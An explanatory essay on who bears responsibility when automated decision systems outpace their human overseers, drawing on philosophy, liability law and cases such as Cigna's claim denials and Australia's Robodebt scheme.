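# Who bears responsibility when automated systems outperform the institutions that oversee them

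## What responsibility means and how a system can exceed its overseers

When an automated system harms someone, lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration ask who is responsible. The question gets harder when the system exceeds the abilities of the institution in charge of it. A benefits agency or a hospital may have full legal authority over software that decides more cases than its staff can read, decides them better than the staff would, or works in a way none of them can explain. A system's overseer is the person or body with formal authority to approve, stop or correct it. Its developer is the company that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use.

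Suppose an official in a benefits agency signs off a thousand machine decisions a day, each stopping a payment that the software has marked as improper. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, the official has just under 29 seconds for each decision. One claimant loses her payment because the software has mixed her up with another person of the same name. She appeals, and a tribunal asks the official why the agency made that decision, but the official does not remember it.

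Before the signature, the supplier that wrote the name-matching rule had warned the agency, after a trial run, that the rule sometimes merged two people's records. The agency's director read the warning, put the software into use anyway because savings were due that year, and set the quota of a thousand.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings "responsibility" has. Karin Boxer analyzes the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. A storm can also be responsible in this causal sense, and the captain himself held the winter storms responsible. Courts held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.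 Doctors in the story also considered him "responsible for his actions", meaning sane enough to answer for them.

In Hart's story, nearly all the responsibility falls on one man. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to systems that involve many people, and keeps four senses of responsibility: causal, moral, role and legal. In the benefits agency, each sense most naturally applies to someone different.

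Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. Porter and colleagues suggest a test in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The supplier's rule passes this test, and it is also what turned this particular decision from right to wrong. But the director's order and the official's signature pass too, which is one way that what philosophers call the problem of many hands arises.

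Blameworthiness requires more. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, had a practical choice not to be (control), and been able to foresee the consequences (knowledge). They must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other. The director meets all of these conditions. The supplier knew about the fault and gave warning, but had no say over the launch. The official could have refused any single decision but could not tell which ones to refuse. The official is still not completely cleared, since someone who signs a thousand unread decisions a day at least knows that they are unread and could have protested. Porter and colleagues treat such answers as matters of degree, which seems right here.

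The official is responsible for preventing wrong decisions, even without the means to do so. Peter Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that public, institutional responsibility of this kind rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. Porter and colleagues add criteria for whether someone *should* have been given the role: the task should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Checking a thousand cases properly under a daily quota fails at least the last two. The two accounts are compatible, because Cane's explains who holds the role and the criteria help to judge whoever assigned it.

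Legal liability is a duty to compensate or to suffer punishment, and here it falls on the agency, which owes the claimant her money. The software cannot be liable because, as Porter and colleagues note, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They also take the common philosophical view that such systems are not moral agents, because a machine cannot choose not to act as it does.

So the supplier caused the error, the director deserves most of the blame, the official held the role and the agency pays. People easily confuse these senses of responsibility. NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is associated with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, as long as investigators remember that causing harm is not enough to make someone liable or blameworthy.

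### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Strict liability is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone acting on one's behalf, and typically falls on an employer.

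That last rule separates paying from causing. As *What's my role?* (2024) notes, a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally at all. Somebody, however, must have committed the wrong, and that matters when a machine did the work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, settled its position on AI in 2026. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a summary of the final statement, the reasoning runs as follows. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person. An AI tool is not a person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does, though an employer can be for an employee who uses it carelessly. If the benefits agency were a private company in England, the claimant would therefore need a careless human somewhere, and in this case she has the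 director. (Against a public body the usual remedy is an appeal, but the logic is easier to see in private law.)

If everyone behaved reasonably, a victim may have nobody to hold liable. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's account of the Taskforce's earlier draft, says that victims usually bear their own losses unless someone was negligent or had promised a result. One exception is a non-delegable duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The Taskforce thinks that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI system causes the harm, even if the decision to use the system was not negligent. The other exception is strict product liability, which does not require negligence. In Britain it covers AI inside a tangible product but not pure software, according to a lawyer who spoke to the Law Gazette about the Taskforce's statement. The European Union's revised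 Product Liability Directive does cover standalone software, according to the law firm Freshfields. The same faulty program could therefore give a victim a product liability claim in the EU but not in Britain.

### Accountability

When the tribunal calls the official in, responsibility means accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines this as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

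Bovens meant each part as a condition. Publishing information does not count as accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it, and nor does consulting people beforehand, because actors give account after the fact. The possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can be effective in securing redress.

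In the benefits case, every formal part is present, but the explanation is empty because the official can truthfully say only that the software recommended the decision. The supplier could explain the rule and the director could explain the launch, but the tribunal has called neither. It can restore the payment without finding out why the agency stopped it.

Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, builds on Bovens but objects that his account describes settled practices, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. It therefore seems to wrongly exempt an actor who denies owing one. Johnson instead treats accountability as a practice that can grow out of demands that at first go unheard, and she thinks that for algorithms it is still forming. She also complains that public debate concentrates on making algorithms transparent, when it is more urgent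 to decide who must answer to whom, and by what standards. As one candidate standard, she cites the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, which holds that institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms produced them.

### Four ways to exceed an overseer

Institutions lose control of systems for different reasons, and terms from research on AI companies help to distinguish them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) studies these companies' use of AI to do their own research and development. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and distinguishes how much oversight the process needs, how much the overseer is capable of, and how much actually happens. The gap that matters is between the oversight needed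 and the oversight achieved, because an organisation can have the capacity for oversight and leave it unused, to save money or through neglect.

*Volume and speed* raise the amount of oversight needed. Suppose the software makes a thousand benefits decisions a day and a proper check of each one takes ten minutes. The official's verification capacity, the number of decisions the official can actually understand and check, is then 48 a day. The official could check a random 48 properly instead of glancing at them all. If the software gets 5% of decisions wrong, the sample has about a 91% chance of containing at least one error, so the agency would soon learn that it has a problem. But the sample would catch only two or three of the day's 50 or so wrong decisions, and the chance that it includes the woman who appealed is under 5%. Sampling lets an institution answer for the system as a whole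 but does very little for an individual whose case was decided wrongly.

Something close to this happened at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, from internal records and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's software flagged claims where the test did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and that company doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months of 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about a hundred hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told the reporters that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors, and a former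 official said that Cigna's legal department had approved the idea for the system. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that it had created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. If the reporting is right, Cigna chose not to hire enough doctors to review the claims, and the doctors who signed the denial letters did not make that choice.

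Adding staff does not necessarily improve oversight. British immigration caseworkers use a Home Office tool that recommends the next action in a case. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), which describes the campaign group's complaint to the data protection regulator, the ICO, caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office has told the ICO that the tool only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either. Both accounts can be true. Caseworkers have the authority to reject a recommendation, but the design makes accepting it easier, so they can end up providing less oversight than they are capable of.

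Exceeding overseers in *accuracy* is a stranger case, because a system that makes fewer errors needs less correction. Johnson gives the example of detecting very small tumours in medical images, where algorithms can find things that people could not have found. But as the system becomes more accurate, the overseer's corrections lose their value. Suppose the benefits software errs in 1% of yes-or-no decisions and a careful official in 2%, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the software is right about two times in three, so an official who always overrides it makes the results worse. Independence is a generous assumption, and an official who has facts that the software lacks may do much better. Still, the duty of care can start to favour using the software. The Taskforce warns that professionals could be liable for *failing* to use AI where a competent colleague would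 have used it.

An overseer with plenty of time may still lack the *knowledge* to tell how a system reaches its results. Johnson notes that this opacity affects both the people who use an algorithm and the people whose cases it decides, and that with machine learning even the programmers do not know exactly how the program reaches its results. A deployer can ask the developer, but commercial secrecy may limit the answer. Testing the system from outside helps, though Johnson warns that such tests are not foolproof. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the work themselves gradually lose the first-hand familiarity they would need to spot a mistake.

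*Reach* means that the system acts where the overseer is not looking. The Home Office has a second tool, which recommends whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation. Privacy International says that the tool also computes a "harm score" that determines how long the tagging lasts, and that this score appears to take effect without meaningful human involvement. If so, the reviewer checks the recommendation but not the score. AI agents have far more room to act without oversight, because they use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human approval of each step. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of the actions their AI systems may take and the human approval that each action needs. Such a list is useful, but it covers only the actions that someone anticipated.

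### Faster and worse, faster and better

A system can handle more cases than its overseers while being worse at deciding them. Suppose again that a careful official errs in 2% of cases. If the software errs in 5%, the agency gets 30 more wrong decisions in each day's thousand than it would at the official's rate. Somebody chose to accept those errors or chose not to measure them, and the ordinary tests of blame and negligence can be applied to that person. It would be strange to begin with the official, who had only 29 seconds for each decision.

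If the software errs in only 1% of cases, the claimant is just as badly off, but the case against everyone else is much weaker because a careful human reviewer with unlimited time would have made more mistakes overall. She probably can't recover anything for negligence, unless someone ignored a fault that was easy to fix, as the director did with the name-matching rule. She needs an appeal that works, or a rule that makes the agency pay without proof of fault.

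Which of these situations an agency is in depends on two error rates, the software's and its own staff's. If the agency takes the software's rate from the supplier and has never measured its staff's, it does not know whether its overseers are improving the system's results or making them worse.

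## Many hands and responsibility gaps: the arguments and the replies

Blame was easy to assign in the benefits agency case because the director had read a warning and ignored it. It would be harder if nobody had written a warning, three committees had approved the launch at different times, and a contractor had chosen the settings. The claimant would still lose her payment, but no one person would stand out as the one to blame.

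When responsibility is hard to assign, political theorists point to the number of people involved, and philosophers of technology point to the unpredictability of the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a volume edited by Nathalie Smuha, distinguishes the two problems using the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each of them bore. In a responsibility gap, nobody would be responsible.

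### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the problem of many hands its standard form in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means.

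Thompson (2017) developed the objections in a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, pointing out that individuals who could not have prevented a failure either suffer unfairly for it or "take responsibility" in public and lose nothing. If only the organisation is responsible, all its members are equally guilty or all are excused, whatever each of them did. A penalty is also less likely to change people's behaviour if they can't reasonably see the failure as theirs.

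Thompson prefers to keep looking for responsible individuals. He uses the ordinary tests, under which a person is responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He thinks these tests seem to clear almost everyone in a large organisation because we accept bad excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse cleared one official, it would clear all the others too, and nobody would count as having caused the outcome. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act.

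He is just as strict about ignorance as an excuse. An oil executive who should have known that mistakes such as skipped procedures were probable, for example because the company rewarded speed, is responsible even without having foreseen which drilling team would skip which procedure. Officials who say they had "no choice" usually mean that they disliked their options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety.

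Blame under this scheme comes in degrees. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the original essay, adds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing proportionately more compensation.

Even so, Thompson admits that the method has limits. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, investigators can find everyone who made a mistake, and their combined blame can still seem far too small for the disaster. He proposes holding people responsible for the design of the organisation. Investigators first separate the individual errors from the structural defects. The organisation then appoints particular people to monitor its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty and another disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many hands caused the disaster.

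These people should be independent and knowledgeable, but Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict, because the best information about an organisation comes from friends inside it. He also concedes that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands.

Thompson's proposal fits automated systems well. The benefits agency can make someone responsible for the ratio of decisions to reviewers, and the quota of a thousand is a design defect that anyone with authority could see. The proposal helps the victims of the first failure less, because nobody holds the new office yet. Thompson says that people who knew about a defect and had the power to fix it may be responsible for the harm. But designs grow over years, and the people who knew about a defect often could not have fixed it.

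### Software and its supply chains

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some fatal. She counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The second was the belief that all software has bugs, which lets programmers treat the harm from a bug as unavoidable. The third was blaming the computer itself, as the benefits agency official did before the tribunal. The fourth was ownership without liability, in which software companies claimed full property rights in their programs but disclaimed responsibility in their licences for what the programs did.

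Only the first of these barriers has much to do with how hard it is to find out who did what. The other three are habits and legal terms that suited an industry, and legislators or courts can change them. Nissenbaum suggested strict liability for some defective software.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe a harder version of the problem. A hospital's scheduling tool might come from a small firm that sends each request to another company's AI model, which runs on a third company's servers. The tool depends on data flowing between all of them, and there may be no one who controls the whole system. Each company can also see only a little way along the chain, a limit that Cobbe and her colleagues call the "accountability horizon". Two other researchers later used the phrase to mean something quite different.

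This is a problem for Thompson's proposal. He was writing about agencies and companies, where someone usually has the authority to reorganise the work. In a supply chain, that authority may not exist, and only contracts connect the parties. But control is rarely spread evenly. A company that supplies a model to thousands of customers can change it for all of them at once, and a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's terms.

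### Matthias's argument about learning machines

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn create a new problem even if only one person builds them and one person uses them. He started from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The manufacturer of a machine transfers control to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do.

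Sometimes nobody has control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. No one blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

His argument is that learning machines will make such cases common:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
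2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict or control what it does once it has learned from its surroundings.
3. They are therefore not responsible for those actions.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Most of the paper defends the claim about lost control. A traditional programmer writes every line and can find and fix any error. In a neural network, the programmer sees only a large table of numbers and has to test the network to infer what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, even testing is incomplete because the machine goes on changing in use. Errors are part of how such a machine works. Genetic programming reduces the programmer's control further because one program writes another. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker can't see it, so the maker learns of a fault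 much later.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower but leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias rejects the reply that nearly all lifts perform well nearly all the time, because that statistic could not guarantee that this error would not happen.

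He adds that we won't give up such machines. Programs simple enough for people to check can't run traffic control or automated diagnosis, and he thinks few citizens would accept going without these services.

Matthias's argument has two limits that matter for present-day systems. First, he treats moral and legal responsibility together and concludes that makers can be neither blamed nor held liable, but strict liability does not require the control he says they lack. He would presumably call it unjust to make them pay, but that claim needs a separate argument, because an order to pay compensation need not express blame. Second, he relies heavily on machines that keep learning after release. Many AI models have fixed weights once training ends, so for them the argument depends on the opacity of the network and the variety of situations it encounters.

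Matthias has since emphasized power more. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Weapons, and three further gaps

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon was unpredictable. The commanding officer ordered the deployment, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for deaths that such weapons cause, and concluded that armies should not use them.

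Sparrow and Matthias describe the same gap but recommend nearly opposite responses. Matthias expects society to use the machines and find new rules, whereas Sparrow would give up the machines. Their examples partly explain the disagreement. Society can use insurance to share the cost of a missed meeting or a lost Mars vehicle, but insurance can't determine who is responsible for the killing of prisoners.

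Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people had been using "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The gap Matthias described is the *culpability gap*, where nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, people who act with the help of a system can't explain or justify to others what they did, as happened to the official who signed a thousand decisions. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that govern them. The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when engineers, managers or users don't know their duties to prevent it or aren't in a position to carry them out.

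A remedy for one of these gaps can leave the others open. If the agency pays the claimant automatically whenever the software fails, she gets her money but no explanation. Full disclosure of the code might satisfy the tribunal without making anyone blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that gaps can arise with systems that don't learn, and the benefits agency's name-matching rule is an example.

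### Replies about knowledge and control

The most natural reply is that the makers and operators had enough control to be responsible. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether autonomous weapons cause harm, even if they can't control each action, and so can be responsible for that harm as commanders. More generally, we can judge someone's choice to release a machine they know is unpredictable.

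Thompson's treatment of ignorance supports this. If foreseeing the *kind* of mistake is enough for blame, the lift manufacturer can't excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee the half-hour wait on the 34th floor. Matthias partly grants the point in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. He considers this separate from responsibility for the wait itself.

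That distinction supports less than he needs it to. A drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian he will hit, and we blame him for the death as well as the drinking. But he should not have been driving at all, whereas a company may be justified in using a learning machine. If the company tested the system, warned its users, and had good reason to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, it took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. This reply therefore closes the responsibility gap only for reckless or careless deployment, which may well account for most of the cases that reach the news.

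Other philosophers deny that responsibility always needs knowledge and control. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including asking for an explanation and demanding changes. These practices can continue even when nobody meets the strict conditions for blame. Tigard is right that a manufacturer can owe an explanation for something it could not have foreseen. Matthias could accept all this but reply that the gap he described, which is about blame, remains.

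In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze compares the makers of AI systems with parents whose child has broken a neighbour's window. The parents may have done nothing wrong, but we would expect them to apologise and pay for the glass, because their lives are bound up with the child's. Goetze calls such a bond "moral entanglement" and thinks that computing professionals have one with the systems they design, so they ought to take responsibility for the harm those systems do. This explains why an engineer who did everything right may still feel that she owes the victims something, which blame does not explain. It is less clear how far the bond reaches. A large model has thousands of contributors, and someone who labelled data for it for a week has a much weaker connection to it than a parent has to a child.

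### Replies that name a different bearer

Matthias looks for someone to blame among programmers, manufacturers and operators. Christian List, a philosopher who works on group agency, thinks an organisation can be a responsible agent in its own right if it can form judgments, reason about what is right and control what it does. On this view, the benefits agency could be to blame even if none of its staff were.

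Holding the organisation responsible is a better answer to the problem of many hands than to Matthias's argument. In an organisation, the person who knows about a fault and the person who could stop the launch are often different people. Each then has an excuse, but the organisation has none, because it had both the knowledge and the power. But if the machine's behaviour was truly unpredictable, the company could not predict it any better than its programmers could. List sees a similar problem with AI systems, and in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) he suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability.

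Thompson adds that a government can fine or condemn an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent, but he warns that individual people always bear the consequences. He objects to sanctions on organisations only when they are the sole response.

The chapter in Smuha's volume explains why most philosophers think the machine itself can't be held responsible for the harm. Blame and punishment make sense only for someone they can affect, and present machines feel nothing. The ability to feel would not be enough, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase. The chapter leaves open whether future machines could meet the conditions for responsibility.

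In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) set aside the question of feelings and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide and assign as it finds useful. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship in harbour and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner lives abroad or hides behind a string of companies. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

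They have in mind an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. They argue that a law requiring every AI system to have a named owner would not help if that owner is dead or untraceable. Even a living owner may claim not to have controlled or foreseen the agent's decision.

This may be the only way to recover money from an agent with no owner. If the agent has an owner, this approach could make matters worse. A ship is valuable and hard to copy, but an owner could leave an agent with almost nothing in its account, let it take large risks, and lose only that small balance when a court seized it. To prevent this, legislators would have to require minimum capital or insurance, and someone would have to provide it.

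### Replies that accept the gap

Peter Königs asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) why it should worry us if nobody is to blame for some of the harm that machines do. He argues that defenders of the idea of responsibility gaps have not made clear exactly when the gaps arise, and that the bad effects they predict do not seem to follow. Matthias's own Mars example helps Königs's case, since people have always lived with accidents that are nobody's fault.

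John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some choices are tragic, in the sense that every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last ventilator. The person who makes such a choice may feel the burden of it for life. Danaher thinks that handing some of these choices to machines could spare people that burden, but only if we accept that no one is to blame afterwards. He had earlier described a less welcome "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves to be punished.

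That desire is a reason to doubt that gaps are harmless in practice, because the public may blame whoever was nearest. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Danaher's argument also works better for some institutions than for others. A doctor may reasonably want relief from a tragic choice, but a minister has a much weaker claim to relief from answering for benefit cuts, because answering for decisions is part of the job.

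### When the machine is better than its overseer

Matthias wrote mainly about unpredictable machines, which can be better or worse than a person, but he also saw that better machines pose a separate problem. He argued that a person can't supervise a machine that has more information, or one that handles too many variables too fast, such as the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejected the idea of having an expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the program if an expert were available.

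Better performance also changes which errors remain. Suppose the first version of the benefits software gets 50 decisions in a thousand wrong, and an official with unlimited time would catch 40 of them, so ten get through. An improved version gets only ten wrong, of which the official would catch two, so eight get through. Fewer claimants suffer, but the share of errors that escape review rises from 20% to 80%, and the official prevents two wrong decisions per thousand instead of 40.

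A reviewer stays useful, however good the program is, if the program's rare mistakes are ones any person would spot at once. But improvements often remove the obvious errors first, partly because developers learn about those from complaints, so the remaining errors tend to be in cases that also confuse people.

This weakens the reply that knowing deployment is itself blameworthy. An agency that ran the first version without review would let through 40 errors a day that it could have caught. But refusing to use the improved version might do more harm than using it, and if the agency has measured both error rates, the eight claimants have been wrongly decided against even though no one acted wrongly. Better performance therefore makes the gap more plausible in the cases where people are better off overall.

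But someone still decides which kinds of errors the machine will make. The developers of Matthias's cancer program chose to have it raise false alarms rather than miss tumours. He thinks they chose correctly, and they probably did, but false alarms also have frightening and expensive consequences for patients. A benefits agency can set its software to stop too many payments or too few. That choice is predictable, a person makes it, and the agency can be asked to defend it even if nobody could have predicted which claimants would lose.

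### A proof that responsibility can run out

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove mathematically that some responsibility gaps are unavoidable. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and they divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. A legitimate division, they say, satisfies four axioms:

- *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the probability of the outcome get a share.
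- *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one share exceeds some fixed minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to one.

The theorem applies only where influence runs in a loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent, as when a doctor follows a program's advice and the program adjusts to the doctor's decisions. The proof also assumes that each AI agent acts partly as its human supervisor would and partly on its own policy, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that whoever affects an outcome can foresee it to some degree.

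Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes is independent of the supervisor's beliefs. Λ is the lowest score in the loop. They argue that no member of the loop, human or machine, can foresee its joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ either. The shares in a loop of |C| members therefore total at most |C| × (1 − Λ), but completeness requires them to total one. No division is possible once Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|, where |C_min| is the total number of members in the smallest loop that contains both humans and machines.

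For one doctor and one program, |C_min| is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. For one doctor and two programs, |C_min| is 3 and the threshold rises to about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.7, the pair can carry at most 60% of the responsibility and the trio at most 90%, and no one carries the rest.

So the longer loop does better because it has more members to share responsibility. By this arithmetic, a company could repair its accountability by adding another participant, which is nearly the opposite of Thompson's worry. That participant could be a machine, because machines can hold shares in the model. In one worked example, a trading system with three members in its smallest loop has an autonomy of 0.621, just under the threshold, and no member can carry more than 38% of the responsibility. If only one of the three is human, the machines must carry at least 62%, although they can neither pay nor deserve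 blame. If shares were limited to humans, the same reasoning would give a threshold of zero for any loop with one human, so even slight autonomy would leave a gap.

The foreseeability bound is the axiom to doubt. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, and fires at a stranger, who dies. The shooter could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the bound limits his responsibility to a sixth and leaves the other five-sixths unassigned, even though no AI is involved. Accidents are nearly always improbable for everyone involved, so the bound conflicts with completeness in ordinary cases. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but to show this they assume that the probabilities of all the contributors add up to at least one, which is false for a rare accident.

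The model also gives no share of responsibility to people outside the loop. It treats the loop's arrangement as fixed and counts only influence on the outcome within it. This excludes the executive who decided to set up the loop, whom Thompson would hold responsible for its design. The formula doesn't include accuracy either, so a hospital loop that saves more patients than its doctors would have saved alone gets the same result as one that saves fewer.

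Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 random artificial systems, each with five humans and five AI agents. The unassigned share was zero in every system below the threshold and positive in every system above it. This result was almost guaranteed, because the computer calculated that share with the formula from the proof, and they acknowledge that the experiments check only internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured these autonomy scores in a working system. They also claim that audits and transparency can't close the gap, but this holds only if autonomy stays fixed. Transparency that let the doctor predict what the program will do would, by their definition, lower the program's autonomy and so could close the gap.

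Courts regularly abandon the axioms, which shows how much depends on them. Strict liability, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil advocates for some harms from AI, drops the foreseeability bound, because a manufacturer pays for the whole injury however improbable it was. Negligence drops it too, since a careless driver who ran a small risk of a crash pays for all the damage if the crash happens. Vicarious liability drops attributability, since the employer need not have caused the harm.

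Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of several defendants. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine both as support for completeness and as a precedent for sharing responsibility within a group. But if three companies are each liable for the whole, their shares add up to three, not one, so completeness fails as an equation. The victim still gets paid, though only once. The company that paid can then usually claim a contribution from the other two, and the companies dispute the percentages without involving the victim.

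## Robodebt: automated debt recovery in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and operated the scheme's software, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law. In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) and appointed Catherine Holmes, a former judge, to lead it. In her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

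The software was simple and did not learn from data. It outperformed its overseers only in the number of cases it could handle. Human Services had compared tax records with recipients' own reports for years, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, required employers to supply pay details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and planned to handle most cases without staff. Repeating the old checks on that many cases would have taken about 52 times as much work. The department expected to save A$1.1 billion from the first 866,857 cases, and those savings depended on omitting the old checks.

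Not every letter led to a debt, but by 27 January 2017 the department had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. Under Robodebt the aim was for no official to look at the decisions, whereas the official in the benefits agency example had 29 seconds for each one.

### How the software calculated a debt

Employers told the tax office how much they had paid a person and over what period. The software divided that amount evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefit. If the averaged figure would have entitled the person to a lower benefit than they had received, the software counted the difference as an overpayment.

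Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year, so the software divides by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight. To calculate the resulting debt, assume simplified rules under which the full payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

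| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. The department also added a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to A$6,435. She was entitled to all of the A$6,500 she received in benefits, but now has to repay nearly all of it.

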